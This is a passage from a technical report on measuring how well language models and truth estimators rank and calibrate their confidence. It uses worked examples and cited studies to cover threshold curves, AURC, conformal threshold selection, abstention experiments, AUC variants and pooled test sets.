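A miscalibrated estimator can also produce a curve that never falls and stays above the line. For example, an underconfident estimator might report 0.6 for every true statement and 0.4 for every false one. Its curve is flat at 100% until it ends at 0.6, even though its probabilities are far too cautious.

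The curve can also hide overconfidence, because each point is an average over all verdicts at or above the threshold. Suppose an estimator gives 100 verdicts at confidence 0.8, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 0.9, of which 95 are right. The curve is at 165/200, or 82.5%, at τ = 0.8 and at 95% at τ = 0.9. It passes both tests, but at τ = 0.8 it passes only because the verdicts at 0.9 raise the average. This matters to a user who is penalized enough for errors that an answer is worth having only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. Half of the answers that user accepts are right only 70% of the time, and together they do more harm than good.

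This is easy to fix by comparing the curve with the mean confidence of the accepted answers instead of with τ. In this example, the accepted answers at τ = 0.8 have a mean confidence of 0.85, but only 82.5% of them are right. The converse then holds, at least for confidence. If the number of right answers equals the sum of the confidences at every threshold, subtracting the totals at neighbouring thresholds shows that the two are also equal at each level of confidence, which is what calibrated confidence means.

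Verdicts of True and verdicts of False need separate curves, because pooling them can hide miscalibration. In an earlier example, verdicts of True at confidence 0.8 were right 70% of the time and verdicts of False at the same confidence were right 90% of the time. The pooled curve is exactly on the line at τ = 0.8, but the curve for verdicts of True is 0.1 below it. If p is calibrated as a probability of truth, the proof above applies to each kind of verdict, so both curves should stay above the line.

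### Why the curve needs coverage beside it

Let B′ be a copy of B with every probability moved halfway towards 0.5, so that 0.95 becomes 0.725 and 0.60 becomes 0.55. B′ has the same information as B and ranks the statements in the same order. But at τ = 0.6, B′ gets 7 out of 7 right and B gets 7 out of 9. Someone who saw only the two curves would prefer B′ at that threshold, even though B′ scores higher there only because it answers fewer statements.

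Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) make this objection to curves plotted against confidence in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. Models differ in how spread out their confidences are, so they keep different numbers of answers at the same τ, and the comparison means little. Ashukha and colleagues recommend an *accuracy–rejection curve*, which plots accuracy against the share of cases rejected. B and B′ have the same accuracy–rejection curve.

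Perfect accuracy on accepted answers is also very easy to reach. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) observes that two different ways of rejecting can both have an accuracy of 1 on the answers they keep. B reaches 100% with seven accepted answers and again with two, and A reaches it with two, so these results differ only in coverage.

To compare A and B fairly, the tester can rank each model's verdicts by confidence and keep the same number of top-ranked verdicts from each. With all ten, A gets 8 right and B gets 7. With the top six, A gets 5 and B gets 6, and with the top four, A gets 3 and B gets 4. With the top two, they tie. The statements kept may differ between models. For example, B's top four include the Lisbon statement, while A's include the Venus statement. A model may do well at equal coverage because it is confident about easy statements, so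 a user who mostly needs help with hard ones should compare the models on those.

Models can also be compared by fixing the error rate and measuring how many questions each can answer. *PredictaBoard* (2025) pairs language models with an assessor, which supplies the score for rejecting questions, and measures the share of questions accepted at error tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. In the ten-statement example, A can answer all ten statements at a tolerance of 20%, and B can answer seven. At 10%, B can still answer seven, but A can answer only two.

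These comparisons depend only on how confidence ranks the cases, so the tester can use any of the usual confidence measures. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) proves that with two possible answers, the larger probability, a version of it rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a measure based on entropy all rank cases identically. Thresholds still need to be converted between measures. For example, a τ of 0.9 on the larger probability becomes 0.8 on the rescaled version. With three or more possible answers, entropy can rank cases differently.

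Ashukha and colleagues are right about comparing models, but people who use a truth estimator set a threshold, τ, on the probability it reports. A curve plotted against τ shows the accuracy they get at that threshold, which an accuracy–rejection curve does not. With both curves, a tester can see whether a model ranks statements poorly or reports miscalibrated probabilities.

### The area under the risk–coverage curve

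A *risk–coverage curve* is an accuracy–rejection curve drawn the other way up. It plots selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, against coverage. The area under it, AURC, turns the curve into one number by averaging the risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. (*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* uses the same initials for the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, for which higher is better.)

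B's seven most confident verdicts are right, so its risk is zero up to 70% coverage. The risk is then 1/8 at 80%, 2/9 at 90% and 3/10 at 100%, and the average over the ten levels is 0.065. A's average is 0.142 if verdicts with equal confidence are put in random order. B's area is less than half of A's, even though B has one more wrong verdict.

Part of the area comes from the number of errors and part from their position in the order. B's area of 0.065 is the lowest possible with three errors out of ten, so its ordering couldn't be better. A has only two errors, and its area would have been 0.031 if they had come last. The rest of its 0.142 comes from giving those errors higher confidence than some correct answers.

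AURC weights the most confident answers heavily. An error in the most confident answer counts at every level of coverage, and it makes the risk 100% when only that answer is accepted. Among ten statements, it adds 0.29 to the area, while an error in the least confident answer adds 0.01. This emphasis suits people who care about confident errors, but one wrong label near the top of the confidence order can change the result a lot. If the area is built from generalized risk, which divides the accepted errors by all the statements, an error in the most confident answer counts ten times as much as one in the least confident answer, instead of 29 times.

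Estienne and colleagues raise a different objection, that AURC ignores the confidence values themselves. B and B′ have the same area, as would a version of B that reported 0.999 wherever B reports 0.95. They call this a major flaw, because users can't interpret a confidence that doesn't match the chance of being right. Their own measure, the average over penalties described earlier, also covers every threshold but penalizes miscalibrated confidence values. Whether the flaw matters depends on who sets the threshold. An engineer who picks τ from labelled data needs only a good ordering, but a user who acts on a reported 0.95 also needs that number to be right. A truth estimator is supposed to serve that user, so AURC can't be enough on its own.

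### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

An engineer with labelled statements can find a threshold by testing, without treating the confidences as probabilities. Suppose at most 5% of accepted answers may be wrong, and a test on 2,000 held-out statements gives these results.

| τ | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
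| 0.95 | 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 900 | 36 | 4.0% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 1,300 | 78 | 6.0% | 95% |

The lowest threshold with an observed error rate under 5% is 0.9, but its true error rate may be 5% or higher. If the true rate were 5%, a result this good would still occur 9% of the time. Picking the best-looking threshold from a list also makes it more likely that its low error rate is due to chance.

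To allow for this, before looking at the results, the tester lists the thresholds, strictest first, and chooses a tolerated chance δ of certifying a bad threshold, say 5%. The tester then works down the list, certifying each threshold if the figure in the last column is at most δ, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.99 and 0.95 pass and 0.9 fails, so the chosen threshold is 0.95, with a coverage of 30%.

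The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the first bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most δ, however long the list is. So with 95% confidence, the threshold it ends on has a true error rate of at most 5%. A tester who doesn't want to fix an order can instead divide δ by the number of thresholds and test each one separately, though this is stricter.

Small samples support only weak guarantees, for the same reason as in the 3/n rule. Even if all n accepted answers are right, an accuracy of α can be certified only if αⁿ is at most δ. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* gives this as the condition for a threshold to be testable under Learn then Test, a general method for certifying settings on held-out data. B's seven right answers at τ = 0.7 would support a claim of only 65% accuracy.

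Geifman and El-Yaniv brought this kind of threshold selection to deep networks in 2017. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* that they reduced the error rate on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, to 2% while still answering for 60% of the images. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses.

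*Conformal methods* take another route to a guarantee. They assume that the held-out statements and the next one are *exchangeable*, which means that any order of them is equally likely. The tester picks the lowest τ for which

(accepted errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of held-out statements and α is now the tolerated rate of error. The chance that the estimator accepts the next statement and gets it wrong is then at most α.

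To see why, suppose we add the next statement to the n old ones and find the lowest threshold at which no more than a share α of all n + 1 are accepted errors. The next statement is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its chance of being an accepted error at that threshold is at most α. The tester can't find this threshold without knowing whether the next verdict is right, so the tester counts it as an accepted error. This can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold never adds accepted errors.

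With the 2,000 statements above and α = 2%, the rule gives τ = 0.9, since 37/2001 is about 1.8%. But at that threshold, 4% of the *accepted* answers were wrong. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* stresses, this type of conformal guarantee limits errors as a share of all questions, not of accepted answers. It also holds on average over possible held-out sets, not necessarily for the one the tester drew. The first procedure is better for someone who will rely on individual answers.

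### Thresholds in an abstention experiment

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* shows how much it matters which score the threshold is applied to. The researchers had Qwen3-14B, an open model, answer short factual questions and compared two ways of deciding which answers to release. The *filter* used the model's own P(True) for each answer, corrected with a simple formula fitted to 500 questions. The *selector* was a small add-on to the same model, trained on 8,000 of its answers to predict which were right, and corrected on the same 500 questions. The researchers tested both on the same answers to 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and 500 from NQ-Open, which the next part of this section covers.

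| Questions | τ | Filter answered | Filter right | Selector answered | Selector right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40.2% | 77.0% | about 41% | 83.8% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% | 2 of 2 | 20.9% | 88.7% |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21.2% | 36.8% | 14.7% | 54.3% |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% | 0 of 1 | 4.3% | 66.2% |

The paper's headline result is that on TriviaQA the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. Those figures pool the two thresholds, and nearly all of the gain in coverage comes from the 0.85 threshold, where the filter released only two answers. The results at 0.65 are better evidence because the two methods answered almost the same share of questions. The selector got about seven more right in every hundred answers there, and that difference has to come from better ordering.

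The researchers also put the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Averaged over the two thresholds, the untrained model answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. Reinforcement learning made it more careful, but not much more responsive to the threshold. When the requested confidence rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by only two percentage points in the version trained on several thresholds with matching penalties, compared with twenty for the selector.

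Part of the reason might be that models can't accurately estimate their own chance of being right. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested this by stating that chance in the prompt, so that the models only had to compare it with the threshold. Even so, when the stated threshold rose by 0.40, the point at which OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 switched to answering rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and in another open model, Tulu 3, it fell. Two of the models gave their own judgment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied figure, so their results are harder to interpret. OLMo 3 relied heavily on the supplied figure and still didn't apply the threshold properly.

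### When the questions change

Every guarantee above assumes that future statements resemble the held-out ones. The NQ-Open rows show that the guarantees can fail when they don't. The researchers fitted both corrections on TriviaQA and applied them unchanged to NQ-Open. On TriviaQA, the selector's correctness was above the line at both thresholds. On NQ-Open, it was well below the line, at 54% for τ = 0.65 and 66% for τ = 0.85. The filter was right only 37% of the time at a threshold meant to ensure at least 65%. By the paper's scoring, both methods did worse on NQ-Open than a program that never answers.

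Some of the shortfall is due to grading. The researchers marked an answer wrong unless it matched a listed answer exactly, and when they rechecked 150 responses, they found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. With those 40 regraded, the selector's average score on NQ-Open was too close to zero to distinguish from never answering. This is a milder failure, but still not evidence that the threshold carried over. One possible remedy is to include questions from other sources when fitting the correction, which the paper says helped an earlier question-answering system by Kamath and colleagues.

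*When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026), a study of TypeSafe's Jev, concludes that judging one proposed answer requires a different threshold rule from choosing among several.

However, a threshold can still work when the questions change. Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and used its stated confidence to decide which answers to keep. Each question had five options, so confidence could fall below 0.5 and the thresholds ran from 0 to 1.

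| τ | Coverage | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

Correctness is above the line at all five thresholds. But the model mostly output round figures such as 0.7 and 0.9, so coverage drops in large steps, and no threshold gives 80% coverage. The last row has one error in 52 answers, which is compatible with a true error rate of almost 9%. Ortiz sensibly leaves out every threshold with fewer than 50 accepted answers.

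Ortiz then cut the number of video frames the model saw from about 18 to 6. At τ = 0.71, the error rate stayed at 9.3% and coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. This is close to ideal for someone relying on the threshold, since the model answered less often and its answers were right just as often. Ortiz reads the result less favourably, because the model lost two thirds of its frames and its mean stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. But losing two thirds of the frames doesn't mean losing two thirds of the information. With no threshold, the error rate rose by only 3.8 percentage points, so a 2.8-point drop in confidence is roughly what calibration requires.

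Another test supports Ortiz's worry more strongly. When the model saw only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while its mean confidence, now taken from token probabilities, fell from 0.871 to 0.861. When it saw only the second half, its accuracy was 78.7% and its confidence didn't fall.

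## AUC ROC for probabilistic answers

Testers often have to compare estimators before anyone has chosen a rejection threshold. For this they mostly use AUC ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It covers every threshold and measures only discrimination.

### The curve for B

To draw the curve, a tester starts with a cut-off above the highest probability and lowers it past one statement at a time, which takes ten steps for B. At each cut-off, every statement with a probability at or above it counts as True. The *true-positive rate* is the share of true statements that count as True, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of false statements that do.

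| Statement passed | B's probability | In fact | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.95 | True | 0.2 | 0 |
| Canberra | 0.90 | True | 0.4 | 0 |
| 97 | 0.80 | True | 0.6 | 0 |
| Great Wall | 0.60 | False | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Kilimanjaro | 0.45 | True | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Venus | 0.40 | True | 1 | 0.2 |
| Danube | 0.30 | False | 1 | 0.4 |
| 91 | 0.20 | False | 1 | 0.6 |
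| Lisbon | 0.10 | False | 1 | 0.8 |
| Moon | 0.05 | False | 1 | 1 |

The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It rises by 0.2 at each true statement and moves right by 0.2 at each false one. Each step to the right has a column under it that is 0.2 wide and as high as the share of true statements that B rated above that false one. The column for the Great Wall statement has height 0.6 and the other four have height 1, so the area is 0.2 × (0.6 + 4) = 0.92.

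The same columns can be used to count pairs of one true and one false statement. Five true statements and five false ones make 25 pairs, and B gives the true statement the higher probability in 23 of them. The exceptions are the statements about Kilimanjaro and Venus, which it rates below the one about the Great Wall. So the area equals the chance that a random true statement gets a higher probability than a random false one, which is the *truth AUC*. A tie adds a diagonal step to the curve and counts as half a pair. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) traces this equality to Bamber and credits Hanley and McNeil with making it widely known.

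Comparing every pair is slow on a large test set, but ranks give the same answer. Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, describe the method. For a truth estimator, the tester ranks the statements from the lowest probability to the highest, adds up the ranks of the n₁ true ones to get S, and calculates

(S − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) / (n₁n₀),

where n₀ is the number of false statements. B's true statements have ranks 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which add up to 38, and (38 − 15)/25 is again 0.92.

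A's truth AUC is 21/25, or 0.84. It rates four of its true statements above every false one, but it rates the fifth, about Venus, above only the false statement about the Moon. That one true statement lowers A's AUC by 0.16, so ten statements are too few to establish much about the difference between A and B.

The calculation needs the probabilities. If the tester keeps only B's verdicts, the ROC curve has a single point between the corners, at a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a true-positive rate of 0.6. The area under the straight lines joining that point to the corners is 0.70. For A, the same calculation gives 0.80. On a balanced test set this area equals the accuracy, so A scores higher even though B ranks the statements better.

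### Truth AUC and correctness AUC

Papers on language models usually report a different measure under the same name. It is the chance that a model assigns higher confidence to a random right answer than to a random wrong one. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) both call this AUROC. This report calls it the *correctness AUC*.

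B has seven right verdicts and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs. The right verdict has higher confidence in every pair, so B's correctness AUC is 21/21, or 1.0. A has eight right verdicts and two wrong ones, which make 16 pairs. Only two right verdicts have higher confidence than the wrong one on Venus, and one ties with it. A tie counts as half, so the Venus pairs add 2.5. The pairs with the wrong verdict on the Great Wall add 7.5, so A's correctness AUC is 10/16, or 0.625.

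Truth AUC is more useful for sorting statements, as when a researcher has 500 hypotheses and the money to test 20. Correctness AUC is useful to someone who already has the verdicts and wants to know which to check. On these statements, B is more confident in each of its correct verdicts than in any of its wrong ones, but it still ranks a myth about the Great Wall above two true statements.

Ties are common in correctness AUC because models often state their confidence in round numbers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) prints a formula that gives ties no credit. Under it, a model that states 90% for every answer would score 0, when it should score 0.5 because its confidence is uninformative.

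Psychologists call performance on the task itself type 1 and the ability to monitor that performance type 2. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) traces this distinction to a 2003 paper by Galvin and colleagues. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports type 1 and type 2 AUCs for models that judged whether they had produced a word pair or received it. Its type 1 AUC uses signed confidence, positive for one answer and negative for the other, which puts cases in the same order as p does.

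In one of that paper's experiments, the models were right about every pair they had produced, so all their errors were on pairs they had received. If a model is more confident about its own pairs, its type 2 AUC goes up, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right from wrong judgments of the received pairs. A truth estimator's correctness AUC can rise in the same way if the model is more confident in its False verdicts than its True ones and is also right about them more often. Calculating correctness AUC separately for True and False verdicts removes this effect. Among True verdicts, confidence is p and the right verdicts are the true statements, so the result is the truth AUC of the statements rated above 0.5.

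Estienne and colleagues object to comparing correctness AUC between systems unless the systems give identical answers. Each system's own mistakes determine which cases count as wrong, so each system is in effect scored on a different task. Suppose B's developers raise its probability for Kilimanjaro from 0.45 to 0.55. The verdict is now right, and accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. But correctness AUC falls from 1.0 to 14/16 (0.875), because the new right verdict has lower confidence than the two remaining wrong ones. Truth AUC stays at 0.92. In Estienne and colleagues' results on trivia questions, Qwen3.5 9B has a higher correctness AUC than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.923 against 0.855, using the probability of the answer's tokens) but makes four times as many errors.

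The objection seems decisive against using correctness AUC to rank models. A model that makes no errors doesn't have a correctness AUC. Truth AUC avoids the problem because the statements' truth doesn't depend on the model. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) addresses part of the problem with an adjustment from psychology. The measure d′ describes how well somebody tells two kinds of item apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ we would infer from the confidence ratings alone if an ideal observer had produced them. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ measures monitoring relative to task performance.

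### What a ranking leaves out

Changing the probabilities without changing their order doesn't affect truth AUC. For example, halving all of B's probabilities ruins its calibration but leaves its truth AUC at 0.92. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that a uniform increase in confidence doesn't change correctness AUC either. Halving the probabilities does lower B's correctness AUC, because it turns every verdict into False. The verdicts are then right only for the false statements, so correctness AUC drops to 0.92, the same as truth AUC.

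*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* gives a small example with four cases and three labels. Squaring every probability raises the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.35 and leaves all the ranking scores unchanged. A different set of probabilities has the same Brier score as the original, 0.27, but its AUC, averaged over the labels, is 0.44 instead of 0.72.

AUC depends only on how answers are ranked, which can be an advantage. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares models' stated confidence, which is often on the wrong scale, with agreement among repeated samples, which can take only a few values. It uses AUC because either signal might rank answers correctly without being a usable probability. AUC is a sensible way to test which signal contains more information, but it is less suitable for evaluating a truth estimator, because users act on the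 number itself.

The base-rate predictor, though calibrated, has a truth AUC of only 0.5, since every pair is a tie. More surprisingly, an estimator can be perfectly calibrated, use the whole range of probabilities, and still fall well short of 1. Suppose its probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A statement with probability p is true with chance p, so the density of p is 2p among true statements and 2(1 − p) among false ones. The share of false statements rated below p is then 2p − p², and

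truth AUC = ∫₀¹ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6,

or about 0.83. Accuracy equals the average confidence, which is 75%. A similar calculation gives a correctness AUC of 13/18, or 0.72.

Nobody could rank these statements better on the same evidence. If the estimator gives 0.6 to 100 forecasts, about 40 will turn out false, but the evidence doesn't show which ones. An AUC of 0.83 may therefore be poor for settled facts but the best possible for forecasts. This AUC is also almost the same as A's 0.84, although A was confidently wrong about two of its ten statements.

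Truth AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, because every comparison involves one true statement and one false one. If the tester replaces each false statement in the example with nine copies, the base rate drops from 50% to 10% and B still scores 0.92. This makes results easier to compare across test sets, provided the false statements are equally hard to spot. Suppose an estimator has an AUC of 0.99 against crude falsehoods and 0.70 against subtle ones. With nine crude falsehoods for every subtle one, its overall AUC is 0.96, and with equal numbers it is 0.85. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes this effect in hallucination detection, where the mix of two kinds of hallucination varies so much between models that the overall AUC can change even when the detector behaves similarly on each kind from model to model.

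### More than two possible answers

Some estimators divide their probability among several options. A fact-checking model, for example, might use "supported", "refuted" and "undecided". Here are six invented claims, two of each kind.

| Right answer | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Supported | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Refuted | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Refuted | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
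| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Undecided | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The simplest approach is to compare one option with the rest. For "supported", the tester uses only that column to compare the two supported claims with the other four. Seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.875. The same method gives 1.0 for "refuted" and 0.94 for "undecided".

Hand and Till instead take the options two at a time. Let A(i | j) be the chance that a random case of option i gets a higher probability of i than a random case of option j does. A(j | i) makes the comparison with the probability of j, and with three or more options the two can differ, so Hand and Till average them. They then average over all pairs of the c options:

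M = 2/(c(c − 1)) × Σ [A(i | j) + A(j | i)]/2.

In the example, supported and undecided claims are hard to tell apart (0.81), while the other two pairs score 1.0, so M is 0.94. With two options, M is the ordinary truth AUC.

The average of the three one-against-the-rest figures is also 0.94, and it always equals M when all the options are equally common. Otherwise, the average gives more weight to common options, while M weights every pair equally. M is therefore the better choice if the mix of options in the test differs from the mix in use.

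Neither method suits a multiple-choice test in which option A means something different in every question. In that case, the tester can turn each option into a separate statement, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and calculate truth AUC as usual.

If the options have an order, such as five levels of harm, the tester can multiply each level by its probability and add up the results to get an *expected level*. The AUC is the chance that, of two actions with different true levels, the more harmful one has the higher expected level. But an action that is certain to be level 3 has the same expected level as one with an even chance of level 1 or level 5, and a guardrail should treat those very differently. The tester can preserve this difference by calculating a truth AUC for each of the statements "the harm is at least level 2", "at least level 3" and so on.

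### Thresholds nobody would use

Hand and Till show that AUC amounts to an average over thresholds. Suppose somebody picks a statement from the test set at random and uses its probability as the cut-off between True and False. When half the statements are true, the average accuracy over all such cut-offs is

1/4 + AUC/2,

which is 0.67 for A and 0.71 for B. But few people would choose most of these cut-offs. At B's lowest, 0.05, it counts everything it is asked about as True.

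This matters when two curves cross, as A's and B's do. A's curve reaches a true positive rate of 0.8 before the first false positive, while B's reaches only 0.6. B's curve then reaches 1 after one false positive, while A's does so only after four. B has the larger area, but A is better for somebody who can accept hardly any false positives.

*Partial AUC* measures the area under only the part of the curve that such a user cares about. Up to a false-positive rate of 0.2, the largest possible area is 0.20, and A gets 0.16 while B gets 0.12. A's higher partial AUC doesn't make it safe to use, because its advantage requires a cut-off between 0.95 and 0.96. At a cut-off of 0.9, A counts the Great Wall myth as True, while B makes no such mistake.

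When true statements are rare, only a very small part of the ROC curve may be usable. Suppose an estimator rates "this action will cause harm" for 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and some cut-off flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. That point is near the ideal corner of the ROC plot, but blocking every flagged action would block 499 harmless actions to stop 18 harmful ones, so fewer than 4% of the blocked actions would be harmful. Limiting false alarms to about ten requires a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An estimator could catch no harmful actions at any rate below that and lose only 0.001 of AUC.

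*Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) calls partial AUC somewhat unsatisfying because it requires a subjective choice of limit in advance. The operator of a guardrail, though, usually knows roughly how many harmless actions it can tolerate blocking. Measuring the false-positive rate precisely is harder, because in a test with 1,000 harmless actions, a single false alarm is already a rate of 0.1%. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on hallucination detection, reports the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 10% alongside AUC and partial AUC. This is a useful addition, but in the example a 10% rate would mean blocking 998 harmless actions.

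A *precision–recall curve* needs no such limit. Recall is another name for the true-positive rate, and precision is the share of statements counted as True that really are true. *Average precision*, a common summary of the curve, is the mean of the precision values at each true statement in the ranking. On the original ten statements, it is 0.91 for A and 0.93 for B. With nine copies of each false statement, it falls to 0.82 for A and 0.73 for B, although neither truth AUC changes. B's average precision falls because nine copies of the Great Wall myth now rank above the Kilimanjaro statement.

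Average precision depends on the base rate, which is also the average score of an uninformative ranking. This makes it realistic for a single application but makes scores hard to compare across test sets. *STEP* (2026) uses the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well confidence detects wrong answers. It treats wrong answers as the positive cases because its models get 60% to 90% of questions right. Chance performance therefore ranges from 0.4 for the weakest model to 0.1 for the strongest, so a stronger model can detect its errors better and still score lower.

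### When AUC doesn't predict accuracy

A good ranking gives accurate verdicts only if someone can find the right cut-off. If the cut-offs were chosen using the same ten statements, A and B would both get nine right. B's cut-off could be anywhere between 0.30 and 0.40, but A's would have to be between 0.95 and 0.96, which nobody could have known in advance.

In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) tested how much this matters on nine data sets from TRUE, a benchmark that recommends AUC for judging whether generated text is faithful to its source. The eleven systems that scored the texts ranged from BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences, to ANLI, an 11-billion-parameter language model. For each data set, Opitz fitted a logistic curve to a system's scores on the other eight and used it to convert the system's scores on that data set into probabilities. Opitz then measured accuracy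 with a threshold of 0.5.

| System | Mean AUC | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| SummacZS | 81.4 | 73.6 |
| Q2 | 80.7 | 75.0 |
| Average of all eleven | 73.9 | 64.0 |

ANLI ranked first by AUC, while Q2, which checks texts by asking and answering questions about them, ranked first by accuracy. Opitz suggests that ANLI's scores were so concentrated at the two extremes that a threshold set on some data worked poorly on other data. Systems that ranked lower by accuracy than by AUC had, on average, more than twice the score variance of those that ranked higher.

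AUC and accuracy can differ widely on a single data set. On one set of summaries, a system called FactCC had an AUC of 75.9 but an accuracy of 18.4%. It ranked the summaries fairly well, but its cut-off, learned on other data, was so far off that reversing every verdict would have raised accuracy to 81.6%.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. Opitz points out that BLEU came last by AUC but second by accuracy on another set. But three other systems had the same accuracy, 89.8%, which suggests that all four gave nearly every text the same verdict. If so, BLEU's AUC of 49.3 was the less misleading figure. Opitz also treats the gap between 73.9 and 64.0 as a sign that AUC is optimistic, but the two measures aren't on the same scale, and even the perfectly calibrated estimator above has an AUC of 83 and an accuracy of 75%. The change of leader was also minor. By Cohen's kappa,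 which corrects accuracy for chance, Q2 and ANLI tied at 40.7 when each used its best method of setting a threshold.

When Opitz fitted the cut-off on part of the same data set, mean accuracy rose to about 72%, so much of the loss came from moving thresholds between data sets. The systems in the study are now very old, and unlike BLEU, a truth estimator is supposed to return probabilities that work with a cut-off of 0.5, so the study is best read as a warning about estimators whose probabilities don't work with that cut-off.

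### Pooled test sets

A more recent criticism of AUC concerns combining groups of cases with different base rates. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example in which an AI agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the attempts and reports each task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task, it gives every attempt the same score, so its AUC is 0.50.

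A truth estimator could do the same with equal numbers of statements from an encyclopedia, where 90% are true, and from a rumour site, where 10% are. If it recognised the source and reported 0.9 for every encyclopedia statement and 0.1 for every rumour, its AUC would be 0.90. It would also be perfectly calibrated within each source, so it would pass a test of multicalibration over the two sources. But it would not help anyone find out which rumours are true.

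*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes pooled AUC as a weighted average,

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within groups) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between groups),

where λ is the share of pairs whose two members come from the same group. With many groups, λ is tiny. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' data, more than 99.93% of pairs combined different tasks or different agents, and a predictor that knew only how hard each task was reached 0.945. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found the same pattern in a token-level measure of certainty. It had an AUC of 0.583 among attempts at the same question and 0.801 across questions, and the pooled figure was 0.799.

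Pooling can also change which method looks best. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tested confidence measures on four sets of questions involving sound and images, with accuracy from about 40% to over 80%. For answers from a Gemini model, a measure called Semantic Volume had the highest pooled AUC, 0.637. When AUC was averaged over the four sets, Semantic Volume scored 0.602, behind another measure that scored 0.610 averaged and 0.612 pooled. The paper therefore relies on the unweighted average over the sets.

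Pooled AUC can also be too low. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) simulated merging two collections of scans. The merged AUC rose when the model's scores were generally higher on the collection with more cancers, and according to the paper, it would fall if they were generally lower there. In the four-case example from *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, comparing cases within each label gives an AUC of 0.778, while pooling all the scores gives 0.597.

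Pooled AUC is appropriate if users will submit a mixture of encyclopedia entries and rumours, because recognising the source is then useful evidence. It can mislead when the decision is within a group. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed agents' attempts under a fixed budget to test when to stop an attempt that a monitor predicted would fail. Stopping early helped only when the monitor's AUC within a task was about 0.84 to 0.93. Monitors given only the early part of an attempt scored 0.50 to 0.55.

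## How current language models score on these measures

Early tests of language models showed that calibration and discrimination do not always improve together. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model was well calibrated on true-or-false questions. They also tested a model trained on human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer, and found that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions had become too extreme. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to a range of chat models and used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The more accurate models had higher correctness AUCs but not lower calibration error.

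### Calibration before and after chat training

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 experiments to find out when language models are calibrated without being trained for it. They compared *base* models, trained only to predict text, with *instruct* models, trained further to follow instructions. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and came from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They were tested on mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA).

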